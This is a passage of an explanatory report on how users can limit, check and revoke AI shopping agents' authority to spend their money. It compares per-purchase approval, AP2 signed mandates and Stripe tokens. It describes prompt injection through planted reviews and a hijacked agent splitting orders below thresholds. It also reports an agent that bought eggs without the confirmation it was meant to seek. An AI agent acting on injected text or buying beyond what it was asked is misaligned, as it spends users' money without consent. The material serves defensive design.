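# Revoking and limiting the authority of AI agents to spend a user's money

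## What standing spending authority is

Standing authority is permission to make payments without asking the account holder each time. Automatic monthly rent payments and streaming subscriptions rely on it. Since 2025, card networks, wallets and AI companies have been building ways to extend this permission to AI agents, which are programs that use large language models to carry out multi-step tasks, such as comparing products, filling a basket and paying at the checkout. An agent with standing authority can decide whom to pay, how much and when. Ordinary automatic payments don't leave all three decisions to someone other than the payer, and the familiar ways of limiting, checking and stopping them developed before payments worked this way.

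### Older recurring payments

A standing order is a payer's instruction to their bank to send a set amount to a named recipient at regular intervals, and the payer can change or cancel it through the bank at any time, according to *Regular payments*, a guide from the Financial Ombudsman Service, the British body that settles disputes between consumers and financial firms. The recipient plays no part in giving or changing the instruction. *Standing Orders*, a guide from Malta's financial regulator, the MFSA, gives rent and life insurance as typical uses and electricity bills as a poor fit because their amounts vary.

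A direct debit suits a bill such as electricity. The payer chooses a business and gives it permission to collect money from their account. The business tells the bank, and from then on it sets the amount and date of each payment. The Financial Ombudsman Service explains that the business must notify the payer before changing either.

With a card on file, the seller keeps a stored credential, meaning payment details (or a substitute for them) that it can use for later charges. Often the customer still starts each payment, and the stored credential only saves them typing. But if the customer has agreed to repeat charges, the seller starts each payment itself. In Britain this arrangement is called continuous payment authority, and the customer can cancel it with either the seller or the card provider.

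A subscription is a contract that a customer can pay for by any of these methods. The seller sets the price and the billing cycle under the contract's terms. Many subscriptions use a negative option, a sale in which the customer's silence counts as consent to be charged. For example, a free trial turns into a paid plan, or an annual membership renews, unless the customer objects. The Financial Ombudsman Service hears from people who did not know they had agreed to a recurring payment, often after a free trial, and from people whose fixed-term agreements renewed against their wishes.

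| Arrangement | Who chooses the payee | Who chooses the amount | Who chooses the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing order | Payer | Payer | Payer |
| Direct debit | Payer, once | Payee, with notice | Payee, with notice |
| Card on file | Payer, once | Payer at each purchase, or seller if the payer agreed to repeat charges | Same as for the amount |
| Subscription | Payer, once | Seller, under the contract | Seller, under the contract |
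| AI agent with standing authority | Agent, within any limits | Agent, within any limits | Agent, within any limits |

### What changes when an agent chooses

In every row but the last, the payer can name the payee before any money moves, whereas an agent may pick the payee minutes before paying. *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, an article by Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues for the American law firm Fenwick, distinguishes agentic payments from ordinary autopay on the grounds that the user defines a goal and the agent decides how to reach it.

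Some agents decide far more than others. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026), a law firm's notes on a June 2026 meeting, describes a range from "if I board a train, pay for it" to "find me the best price". In the train case, the traveller chooses the railway and when to travel, the railway sets the fare, and the agent only makes the payment. The agent chooses the seller and the amount only towards the other end of the range.

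That discretion makes the payments harder to check. A tenant can recognize a correct rent payment at a glance because the amount and date are the same each month, but an agent's purchases have no expected amount. An $83 supermarket charge could be a sensible weekly shop, a duplicate order, or a price that nobody should have accepted, and the user has to check the items and their prices to find out.

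With a direct debit, the payee sets the amount, and everyone knows this. An agent is supposed to choose for the user, but a company with its own commercial interests runs it. Some participants at the roundtable feared that with an agent from a large technology platform "the consumer risks being the product rather than the principal", the principal being the person for whom an agent acts.

Unlike a standing order, an agent can create new recurring payments. When an agent accepts a free trial, it gives the seller standing authority to charge the user, and that authority may well outlast the agent's.

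### A household agent

For example, a household might let an agent restock its groceries and cleaning supplies. The agent may spend up to $150 per purchase and $600 per month at three named shops, for 90 days. In the second week, it finds that one of the shops waives delivery fees for members, and it signs up for a membership at $15 a month.

The most the agent can spend under these limits depends on what "month" means. Four purchases at the $150 cap use up the monthly limit of $600. If a month is 30 days, the agent can spend at most $1,800 over the 90-day term. If it is a calendar month, an authority that starts on 20 January covers parts of four months, and the maximum rises to $2,400.

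The membership is within every limit on the day the agent buys it, because the shop is a named one, the sum is small, and plenty of the month's budget is left. But the shop now has a stored credential and an agreement to charge it. Whether later charges count towards the $600 depends on who keeps the running total, since the agent's software may never receive a record of payments that the shop starts itself. The 90-day limit also doesn't oblige the shop to stop charging on day 91, so the membership costs $180 a year unless someone cancels it.

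### The parties and the four acts

Five parties are involved in these payments. The user owns the account. The agent provider runs the AI agent for the user, as Meta does with its assistant Muse. A wallet or bank holds the card details or the money and decides whether to release a payment. The card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, carries the request between the seller's bank and the user's. The seller takes the order. One company can play several of these roles. For example, OpenAI runs agents and a wallet, and a large shop can offer customers its own agent.

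The user creates the authority by granting it. A mandate is the record of what the payer has authorised, such as the permitted payees, the amounts and the end date. An open mandate sets limits for purchases not yet chosen, as the household's rules do. A closed mandate covers one specific purchase and amount, such as $62.40 for a particular basket at one of the three shops. The terms "open mandate" and "closed mandate" come from the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases by agents.

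Bounding means setting the limits. A cap limits the size of each payment, here to $150, but not the number of payments. A budget limits total spending across many payments, here to $600 a month, so somebody has to track the total. Expiry is the date the authority ends unless the user renews it.

The means of payment can carry limits too. A payment token is a substitute for card or account details, and its issuer can restrict it to one seller, one amount or a short period. The mandate records what the user allowed, while the token controls which payments go through. If the household gives its agent an ordinary card number, the agent can pay at a fourth shop as well as at the three in the mandate. A token that works only at those three prevents this.

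Numerical limits can't capture everything the user meant to allow. *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026), an article on the payments news site PYMNTS, points out that an agent can stay within a company card's spending limit and still exceed its purchasing authority. Similarly, if the household agent spends $140 on a garden chair at one of the named shops, it breaks none of the four limits, even if the user never meant to allow that purchase.

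Auditing means comparing the payments with the mandate and with what the user wanted. It can happen while the authority is in effect or after a dispute has begun. It requires records of the mandate and of each purchase. A card statement that lists only a shop and a total is not enough, because it doesn't show what the agent bought.

Revocation is when the user ends an authority before it expires. The revocation delay is the time between revocation and the moment when no further payment can go through. If the user revokes on day 40 while an order is waiting at one of the shops, the delay lasts until that order, too, can no longer draw money. The membership has to be cancelled separately, because the shop's right to charge for it does not depend on the agent's authority.

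While shopping, an agent reads product pages, reviews and messages from sellers. Its language model takes in this text alongside the user's instructions and cannot reliably tell the two apart. This exposes the agent to prompt injection, which is text placed where an AI agent will read it and written to make the agent act against its user's wishes. For example, someone could post a review at one of the three shops telling shopping agents that this household has already agreed to the premium plan. A person would ignore it, but an agent might sign up. The spending limits matter most here, provided that the wallet or bank enforces them rather than the agent. A hijacked agent could then waste at most $150 per purchase and $600 a month, and only at the three shops, though it could still open memberships that keep charging after its own authority has ended.

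### Agent payments in December 2026

Many consumer agents still can't complete a purchase on their own. Muse asks the user for final approval, and so does ChatGPT Wallet, which requires a security check for every purchase, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). But in September 2026, Mastercard launched an option that lets people give an agent a virtual card and allow it to buy without asking each time, according to Sataua's *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (2026). Cardholders can cap the spending, restrict the retailers or require approval. The household's arrangement is therefore close to something people can already buy.

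Few people seem to want to give AI agents standing spending authority yet. In a survey that the payments company ACI Worldwide commissioned, 7% of British and American fashion shoppers said they would let an AI assistant buy without approval under conditions set in advance. Many people enjoy choosing clothes, so the figure for washing powder may be higher.

Usage is also hard to interpret. x402, a payment protocol from the crypto company Coinbase, had reportedly enabled more than 150 million transactions by June 2026. Clifford Chance records that volumes had since tapered off, which raised the question of whether incentives had driven the early numbers. By October the industry was more optimistic. Mastercard's head of product called the arrival of personal agents like Muse a "turning point" (Roberts, *AI agents are shopping like never before*, 2026).

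Banks and sellers have not agreed on whether to accept purchases made by AI agents. JPMorgan Chase blocks agents that shop with a card number a customer has given them, while agents already use cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026) reports that Amazon has moved to block Muse and that United Airlines has announced restrictions on agents. Participants at the June roundtable could point to no recognised legal framework for delegating payment authority to an AI agent.

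The best agents now handle money competently, but others do not. In tests for *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each failed only one of the 80 payment tasks and made no payment or budget errors. GPT-6 Astra passed all 26 adversarial tasks, while GPT-6 Luna, from the same company, passed two. How much authority is safe to grant therefore depends heavily on the model, which a provider could change halfway through the household's 90 days.

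### Four answers and where they part

One way to control an agent's spending is to have a person approve every purchase, which removes standing authority altogether. Another is to have the user sign limits in advance and have software outside the agent check each payment against them. A third relies on legal rights attached to the account, which let its holder stop payments, receive warnings and claim refunds whatever the agent has done. The fourth lets the agent use its discretion but requires it to act in the user's interest, a duty that one participant proposed at the June roundtable.

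Products can mix these. Mastercard's card offers limits and optional approval, and the company told Sataua that the usual card protections would apply. The answers still pull apart on several points:

- How much attention people pay. Approval protects only those who look at what they approve, and refund rights mostly help those who read their statements. Signed limits demand care once, at the start. A loyal agent demands the least, which is its appeal and also the worry about it.

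- How hard sellers make it to refuse or cancel. A user who approves each purchase might turn the $15 membership down, but approval is no help later with a cancellation page designed to wear people out. An agent could do that work if the seller lets it in.

- Whether limits hold when payments add up. *SoK* (2026), a survey of payments between agents on blockchains, warns that a sequence of valid transactions can breach the intended boundary through repetition, splitting or timing. Several agents sharing one budget make matters worse, because the remaining sum is then no longer a simple local counter, as *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) explains.

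- How far revocation reaches. Cancelling the agent's mandate leaves the shop's stored credential where it was, so signed limits may need help from account rights.

- What the records prove, and who pays for a mistake. Signed limits should leave the clearest evidence of what the user allowed, but evidence does not allocate a loss. When Sataua asked Mastercard who would be responsible for an incorrect or unauthorised purchase, the company pointed to its record of the cardholder's instructions and did not say who would ultimately be responsible if an agent went outside them.

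## Approving every purchase

The most cautious way to let an agent shop is to grant it no standing authority. The agent may search, compare and fill the basket, but it must stop at the checkout and ask for approval. The user sees the item, the seller and the total, and no money moves until they approve that purchase, for example by pressing a button or holding a finger to their phone. Each approval creates a closed mandate, and the user never issues an open one.

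### The case for asking every time

Much of the appeal of per-purchase approval is that the agent buys nothing if the user doesn't respond, whereas under a negative option the user is charged unless they object. If the user falls ill or forgets that they set up a shopping agent, new purchases stop. There is also very little to revoke, because the agent has permission only for the orders the user has already approved.

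Approval also lets the user stop purchases that nobody foresaw. They see the $140 garden chair and the $15 delivery membership before the agent buys them, and can decline either one even if the household has no rule against it.

Approving every purchase also protects the user against prompt injection. If a planted review leads the agent to try to sign up for a premium plan, the user still has to approve the purchase, whereas spending limits would only cap the loss. The user also depends less on the quality of the model. If the provider switches to a weaker one halfway through the 90 days, the user will see more bad proposals, but the model can't make the payments without approval.

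Approving every purchase requires somebody to be available whenever the agent is ready to buy. An agent waiting for approval can't buy a concert ticket that goes on sale while its user is asleep, and the groceries come late if the user misses a notification on a flight. How much this matters depends on why the user wanted an agent. One more tap hardly matters to someone who wants help comparing washing machines, but it defeats much of the purpose for someone who never wants to think about buying washing powder again.

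### A purchase in ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI built ChatGPT Wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, and launched it on 13 November 2026. For now it is open only to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States who are at least 18 and hold an eligible card from a US issuer. They use it through dots, OpenAI's personal agents. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI started small to learn from real use.

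The user adds a card once. Suppose their agent then puts together the household's $62.40 basket. Before the agent can pay, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, and approves the purchase with a security check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. This creates a record of what they allowed the agent to buy. The card network then issues a payment token (Pogorelec, 2026, *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*), which has its own security code and expiry date. The charge goes to the user's real card, but neither the shop nor the agent sees its details.

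The token works in an ordinary checkout, so the shop doesn't need a new way to take payment. The shop's fraud software may still reject the order, because retailers have tuned such software to stop automated buyers. The user keeps the card's rewards and its protections for eligible disputes, such as one over a defective item.

The token doesn't exist until the user passes the security check, so an agent that fails to ask for approval has nothing to pay with. The network's restrictions on the token then determine how closely the payment must match the approval. If the token works only at the approved shop and for the approved amount, the shop can't add $20 afterwards, as it could if the token had only an expiry date.

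OpenAI expects users eventually to "delegate purchases entirely to their agent by setting clear parameters", Steele reports, such as spending limits, purchase categories and time periods. Users would approve those purchases in advance, again with biometric checks and a record. When Visa and OpenAI announced a partnership in June, one possibility was that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, would buy computing services by itself within limits the user defines, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026).

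### When the agent is only told to ask

Some products ask for approval but can't enforce it. ChatGPT's agent mode asks permission before actions such as making a purchase, and OpenAI has trained it to refuse bank transfers, according to AARP, the American organisation for older people. These safeguards depend on the model behaving as trained. If it fails to ask, the training doesn't stop the payment, whereas a wallet that withholds the payment token until the user approves does.

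OpenAI's first widely known failure of this kind involved Operator, an early agent that could use websites. In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered", and gave it his address and his logins for grocery delivery services. Operator ordered the eggs for $31.43, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*. Fowler had asked only for a price comparison, and OpenAI had said that Operator would seek confirmation before buying anything.

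OpenAI told the Washington Post that Operator had made a mistake. The company was looking into why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", and said it had begun tightening the confirmation requirements and improving how it detects ambiguous situations in which the model should ask.

Agents have improved enormously since then, as the *Agent Money Benchmark* results show, but the egg purchase is still a useful case because spending limits would probably not have prevented it. The bill was far below the household's $150 cap, and people would likely put a grocery service on an approved list. Fowler objected that he hadn't asked to buy anything, and asking him to approve the purchase would have caught that.

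Even a wallet like OpenAI's might not have helped him, because Operator was using his accounts with the delivery services and presumably paid with a card saved in one of them. A wallet that withholds its own tokens can't stop an agent from using a card saved with a shop. Anyone who wants to be sure of approving every purchase therefore has to remove saved cards from every account the agent can enter.

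The approval screen also needs protection. If the agent writes the description of the purchase, a hijacked agent could present a premium membership as a delivery fee, and the user would unknowingly approve the membership. A safer design would have the wallet take the items and the total from the seller's checkout, though the user would still have to read them.

### Whether people read what they approve

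Per-purchase approval relies on users judging each payment before they approve it. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from programming. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, traditionally asked for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and describes an "approval fatigue" in which people stop paying close attention. By August 2026 the figure had reached 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

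A 97% acceptance rate proves little by itself, because most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve nearly all of them too. The settings that users chose are more informative. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules were very broad, with 5% of users allowing any command and another 43% allowing nearly as much, such as anything that runs through Python. Overall, 62% of users had either clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used a mode that skips permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

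The share of users with such rules was also growing, by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. This fits the idea that people tire of prompts as they gain experience, but the figure covers all users and doesn't follow individuals, so new users with different habits could account for part of the growth.

Anthropic also reports a controlled experiment that tests attention more directly. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

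Fatigue may not explain all of that drop. Anthropic doesn't report whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random, and testers who click quickly are likely to see more prompts. The people who saw the dangerous command late could therefore have been less careful from the start. But even among people who saw it early, before they had much time to get tired, five in six approved it.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most prompts with auto mode, in which software reviews each action and blocks the risky ones. The software caught 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, and testers stopped only six that it missed. The comparison probably overstates the software's advantage, since the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose.

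Anthropic doesn't think the software reviews actions better than a careful person does. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond its instructions, the software let 17% through. The company called switching to auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. But most people don't seem to review carefully for long.

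### From commands to payments

Shoppers would probably do better than these testers. Almost anyone can understand "garden chair, $140", whereas reading a shell command takes expertise. Shoppers are also spending their own money, and they face far fewer prompts. Anthropic says that developers make dozens or hundreds of these decisions every day, whereas a household might get two or three a week. A family buying groceries will hardly ever get 50 prompts in one session, so the 5% catch rate found after that many will rarely apply.

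The shopper's task is harder in other ways. The experiment used clearly dangerous commands, but many bad purchases look fine. An $83 basket may contain a second bottle of detergent that nobody needs, or cost $12 more than the same goods at another shop. The user would notice the higher price only by doing the comparison they had delegated to the agent. A fingerprint check makes it hard for anyone else to approve the purchase, but the user can still approve it without reading it, because people use the same gesture to unlock their phones all day.

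Users may check purchases even less carefully as agents become more reliable. If 199 of every 200 proposals are fine, reading them all seems like a waste of time, and the user gets almost no practice at spotting the one that isn't.

So the rates from Claude Code shouldn't be applied to payments. But in both settings, a recorded approval is weak evidence that anyone looked at what they were approving. This matters for disputes as well as prevention, because a fingerprint recorded for a $62.40 basket will look like informed consent whether or not the user read the list.

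### Keeping approval for the purchases that matter

Defenders of approval could reply that the agent should ask less often, so that the user approves only purchases that are large, unusual or non-refundable. Data from Claude Code offers some support for this. Anthropic reports that users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the whole plans Claude presents for approval, so people evidently do push back on some questions. This is weaker evidence than it looks, however, since a programmer may reject a safe plan just because they prefer a different approach.

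The household example shows roughly how much a threshold would change. Suppose that each month the agent places eight routine orders of about $40 and one bulk order of $120, or 27 orders over 90 days. With the $15 membership in the second week and the $140 garden chair in the third month, the agent makes 29 purchases. Spending stays within the $600 monthly budget, peaking at $595 in the month of the chair.

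| Rule | Prompts in 90 days | What goes through without a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before every purchase | 29 | Nothing |
| Ask above $100 | 4 | 24 routine orders and the membership |
| Ask above $100 and before any recurring charge | 5 | 24 routine orders |

Asking about every purchase produces only about one prompt every three days. A $100 threshold reduces this to four prompts in total, but it misses the membership, whose first payment is below the threshold even though it can start a long commitment. Requiring approval to start recurring charges adds one prompt and catches the membership. None of these rules prompts the user when the membership renews, because the shop starts those charges itself.

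Five prompts protect the household better than 29 only if people read them carefully enough to make up for the bad purchases that no longer trigger a prompt. Suppose that people who approve every purchase catch a share *p* of the money at risk from bad purchases. With a threshold, a share *s* of that money is in purchases that trigger a prompt, and people catch a share *q* of that. The threshold does better when *s* × *q* is greater than *p*.

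In this example, the household spends $1,505 over the 90 days, including three membership charges. The five purchases that trigger a prompt account for 36% of that ($545). If bad purchases are spread evenly across spending, *s* is 0.36. With the testers' 13.6% as a stand-in for *p*, people would have to catch about 38% of the bad purchases they see, nearly three times the testers' rate, for the threshold to prevent more loss than approving every purchase. But bad purchases may well cluster among the large and unusual ones. If those account for 80% of the money at risk, a catch rate of 17% is enough. The threshold also avoids 24 interruptions, and many people would accept a wrong $40 grocery order in exchange.

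With a threshold, however, the household no longer approves every purchase. The agent has standing authority below $100, so a hijacked agent could place six $99 orders in a month, $594 in all, without asking for approval. Only the monthly budget would stop a seventh. The household then relies on limits it set in advance, and therefore on whoever enforces them.

Someone also has to decide which purchases are unusual. A wallet can check the amount and perhaps whether the seller is new. It can't easily detect that a garden chair doesn't belong in a grocery order, or that a ticket is non-refundable unless the seller says so. Software that makes these judgements can misjudge what the user has agreed to. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its reviewing software had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, a request to "clean up" some work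 doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite its history. A shopping agent would have the same difficulty with "get what we need for the party", which may or may not cover $90 of wine. The safest thresholds are therefore crude ones that the wallet can enforce by itself: an amount, a new seller or any recurring charge.

### An experiment with real purchases

A field trial could settle most of this. Researchers would recruit households that already use a shopping agent and randomly assign them to three groups. One group would approve every purchase, another would approve only recurring charges and purchases above $100, and the third would have spending limits but no approval prompts. All three would use their own money for at least 90 days, so that the novelty could wear off.

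With the participants' general consent, the researchers would make the agent propose one bad purchase to each household at a random time. It might be a duplicate order, an overpriced item, an unwanted membership or something the household would never buy. The researchers would cancel the order and refund any money before it caused harm. All three groups would draw from the same set of bad purchases, so some would fall below the threshold and produce no prompt in the second group. If the researchers weighted each bad purchase by its cost, they could compare *p* with *s* × *q* directly from the share that each group stopped. The third group would show how many mistakes people find afterwards without being asked. The researchers should also count the good purchases that people lost because they didn't answer in time.

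For a simple comparison of catch rates, the trial would need only a little over 600 households per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 14% and 20% at the usual 5% significance level. If people who are asked to approve every purchase still stop most of the bad ones in the third month, the case for granting no standing authority is strong, at least for those willing to put up with the prompts. If they stop one in seven, as the testers did, most of the protection will have to come from something other than the user's attention at the checkout.

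## Signing limits in advance

If users often miss bad purchases at the checkout, they could set the agent's spending limits beforehand and let software check each payment. The user reads and signs a list of limits once. The agent then buys without asking, and a wallet or bank compares each payment with the limits before releasing any money. For the household, one decision on the first day replaces as many as 29 approvals over 90 days.

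### Why a deceived agent can do only limited damage

Google announced its version of this idea, AP2, in September 2025. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and requires anyone who uses the protocol to treat every agent as a potential attacker.

The wallet checks each payment against the spending limit, and a deceived agent can't affect that check. Suppose a planted review convinces the household's agent to buy a $900 television. To pay, the agent needs a payment token, which only the wallet can release. The wallet first runs a few lines of ordinary code that compare $900 with the $150 cap, and then withholds the token. The code doesn't take reviews or the agent's reasons as input, so the attacker can't use them to change the result. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) describes a similar checking system and gives its worst case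 as "full use of granted scope".

A signed limit is a stronger guarantee than any that depends on the model's behaviour. A filter that catches 99% of injected instructions lets one attack in a hundred through, and attackers can keep trying. Checking a $900 purchase against a $150 limit gives the same result every time, whichever model the provider uses and however closely the user is watching.

The guarantee fails if the agent can change the limits or sign new ones for itself. It also fails if the wallet miscounts past spending, a real danger when several agents or wallets share a budget. The agent must also have no other way to pay, such as a card saved with a shop. Racioppi proposes putting the checking software between the agent and every outside service, and having those services refuse all other connections. A household can't make three shops do that, so it would have to delete its saved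 cards.

A careless signature can also cost more than a careless approval. Someone who approves a bad basket without reading it loses the price of the basket, but someone who signs for $6,000 a month instead of $600 could lose far more. People may well read more carefully when they have to do it only once, but Anthropic's testers were careless even early in a session, so relying on that would be unwise.

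### A purchase under AP2

AP2 relies on digital signatures. A signer uses a private key to sign a document, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and whether anybody has changed it since.

The protocol divides the user's authority between two mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and from which shops, and a payment mandate covers how much it may pay, to whom and from which card. Each can be open or closed. Under version 0.2, which AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out, the household's $62.40 grocery order would go like this:

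1. The agent drafts the household's limits as an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate.
2. A trusted surface shows them to the user. This is a screen that runs on ordinary software with no language model, for example in a wallet app or a browser. The user confirms with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates with the user's key. The signed text includes the agent's public key, so a thief who copies the mandates can't use them.
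3. Some days later, the agent fills a basket. The shop lists the items and prices in a checkout document and signs it.
4. The agent writes a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate for this basket, and signs them with its own key. Both contain a hash of the shop's checkout document, which is a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the document.
5. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the wallet. The wallet checks the signatures and tests the $62.40 payment against every payment limit, and the card network may do the same. If the payment passes, the wallet releases a payment token for it.
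6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the shop. The shop confirms that the basket is the one it signed and that it meets the checkout limits. The shop's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this basket, and the payment goes through.
7. The processor signs a payment receipt for the agent, the wallet and, where relevant, the network. The shop signs a checkout receipt for the agent. These receipts could later help to settle a dispute.

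The language model may do the shopping, but AP2 requires ordinary code to do all the checking. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* also suggests that ordinary code in the agent's own software inspect each closed mandate before signing it. This makes honest mistakes less likely, but the cap and the list of shops are enforced even without it, because the wallet checks them again.

The wallet and the shop enforce different limits. The wallet receives the amount and the payee but only a hash of the basket, so it can't check the items. The shop checks them, but it profits from the sale, so a dishonest shop could ignore a rule about what the agent may buy. It still couldn't make the wallet release more than $150.

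AP2 also lets the agent provider show the user the limits on its own trusted surface and sign the mandates with its own key instead of the user's. This is easier to set up because the user needs no special credential, but wallets and shops have to trust each provider to obtain real consent. The provider must also keep that key out of the agent's reach, or a hijacked agent could write itself a new mandate with higher limits.

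If a wallet or shop doesn't recognise one of the limits, it must treat the purchase as failing that limit. It can then ask the user to approve that order directly. A shop can also bring the user back to confirm if it is unsure whether it can supply what they want.

### What each payment limit means

AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines each limit along with the rule for checking it. The household would need five of them:

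| Limit | Rule | Household's setting |
|---|---|---|
| Amount range | The payment must lie between a minimum and a maximum, in the right currency | $0 to $150 |
| Allowed payees | The payment must go to a seller on the list | The three shops |
| Execution dates | The payment date must fall between the earliest and latest dates | A 30-day period |
| Recurrence | Enough time must have passed since the last payment, and the number of payments must not exceed any maximum | On demand |
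| Budget | Past spending plus the new amount must not exceed the maximum | $600 |

Other limits can restrict which cards the agent uses, or tie a payment mandate to a particular checkout mandate.

A wallet can check the amount, payee and date from the mandates alone. To check recurrence and budget, it also needs a record of the agent's earlier purchases. If *S* is the total of earlier payments under the mandate, *a* is the new amount and *B* is the budget, the payment passes only when *S* + *a* ≤ *B*. The wallet then adds *a* to *S*.

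Suppose the household has spent $560. A $40 order passes because it brings the total to exactly $600. The $62.40 basket would bring the total to $622.40, so the wallet rejects it, even though the basket is under the $150 cap.

Version 0.2 of AP2 appears to use inconsistent units. It defines the amount range in cents, so the household's $150 cap is written as 15000, but its example budget is written as 1000.00, which looks like dollars. If one company wrote the household's $600 budget as 60000 and another read that number as dollars, the limit would be $60,000. The opposite mistake, reading 600 as cents, would limit the agent to $6. Careful testing between companies should catch these mistakes, but a valid signature doesn't guarantee that everyone agrees on what the user signed.

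### Encoding $600 a month

A single AP2 mandate can't express the household's rule of $600 a month over many purchases, because the mandate's budget is one running total that never resets. AP2 has a monthly recurrence setting, but it spaces payments about a month apart. That would suit a monthly delivery of contact lenses, but it would allow only three grocery purchases in 90 days instead of 27.

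The household could instead sign one mandate with a budget of $1,800 for the whole period and no minimum gap between purchases, but the agent could then spend it all in the first week.

The household can solve the problem by signing three dated mandates, for days 1 to 30, 31 to 60 and 61 to 90, each with a $600 budget and otherwise the same limits. AP2 allows an agent to request several mandates at once, so the user could approve all three in one sitting. If the household wants the budget to follow calendar months, it may need four mandates instead.

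AP2 also lets its users define new kinds of limit, so someone could add a budget that resets. Since wallets must refuse limits they don't recognise, that budget would work only with wallets that support it.

It is unclear how the three mandates handle repeat purchases. Under AP2, an agent may present an open mandate again only if the last attempt was rejected. This rule is meant to stop a hijacked agent from paying for several baskets with permission for one. Taken literally, it also blocks the household's second grocery order, which the recurrence limit is meant to allow. The sensible reading is that recurrence creates an exception, but the designers should state this explicitly before wallet developers interpret the rule differently.

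Restricting what the household buys is harder still. AP2's item limit requires a basket to contain exactly the items and quantities the user listed, or alternatives the user allowed. This works well for "one pair of these shoes, in red or blue, and one pair of socks". A family whose groceries change from week to week would have to sign a new list for each basket or leave the items open. The household leaves them open, so the $140 garden chair passes every check.

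### Stripe's resetting limit

Shared payment tokens from Stripe, a payments company, can almost do the reverse. They let a seller charge a card without seeing its number, according to Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*. Each token has a maximum amount, works for one seller, and can have an expiry date. The agent usually sets the maximum to the price of one order, so the token's limit is much like a closed mandate's.

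But a version of Stripe's Ruby library includes a recurring interval, after which the amount limit resets. With a monthly interval, a single token could let the agent spend up to $600 at a shop every month until the token expires.

The household uses three shops, so it would need three tokens, which wouldn't share a total. If each allowed $600 a month, the agent could spend $1,800 a month. If each allowed $200, the total would stay within $600, but the agent couldn't spend $250 at any one shop, even in a month when the household bought nothing elsewhere. AP2 can add up spending across shops but can't restart the total each month. Stripe's tokens can restart monthly, but each covers only one shop.

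The tokens also lack a separate cap on each purchase. Stripe's *Create a SharedPaymentIssuedToken* lists a maximum for the total the seller can capture with the token, so a token with a $600 maximum would allow a single $600 purchase.

Finally, the agent's side sets a token's limits, without the user's signature. This is safe only if ordinary software chooses the limits, because an attacker could manipulate a language model into choosing higher ones. A provider could combine the two systems by having the user sign an AP2 mandate and issuing tokens only for payments that pass the mandate's checks.

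### The largest authorised loss

The largest authorised loss is the most money that can leave the account through payments that pass every check. For one AP2 mandate with a budget *B*, a cap *c* on each purchase and at most *n* purchases, it is the smaller of *B* and *n* × *c*. For several mandates, it is the sum of these amounts.

The household's three dated mandates therefore allow a loss of at most $1,800, and only a smaller budget would reduce that maximum. Lowering the cap from $150 to $120 wouldn't change it, since a hijacked agent could make five purchases a month instead of four. A limit of nine purchases a month wouldn't change it either.

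The total is the same for one $1,800 mandate, but the agent can spend the money much faster. The table assumes the tokens reset every 30 days.

| How the household sets its limits | Most it can lose in one day | In the first 30 days | In 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mandate with the $150 cap and no budget | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| One mandate with an $1,800 budget | $1,800 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
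| Three dated mandates with $600 budgets | $600 | $600 | $1,800 |
| Three resetting tokens of $600 | $1,800 | $1,800 | $5,400 |
| Three resetting tokens of $200 | $600 | $600 | $1,800 |

Dated mandates give the user time to react. A user who notices a problem on day 20 and stops the agent loses at most $600, because the next budget doesn't open until day 31. But an attack that began on day 30 and continued on day 31 could still take $1,200 in two days.

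A patient attacker might let the grocery orders go through so that nobody notices. The household's routine orders come to $440 a month, which leaves the attacker $160 a month, or $480 over the whole period. The household therefore has a reason to set its budget close to its normal spending. At $460 a month, the wallet would approve all the routine orders and the $15 membership but refuse the garden chair, and the largest possible loss would fall to $1,380. It would also refuse a second bulk order before a birthday party, which the agent could then ask the user to approve separately.

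These figures exclude charges that bypass the mandates, such as renewals of the delivery membership. The only option Stripe's reference lists for a seller that wants to save the card is to reuse it while the customer is present at the checkout. An automatic renewal would presumably need some other permission.

### Verifiable Intent

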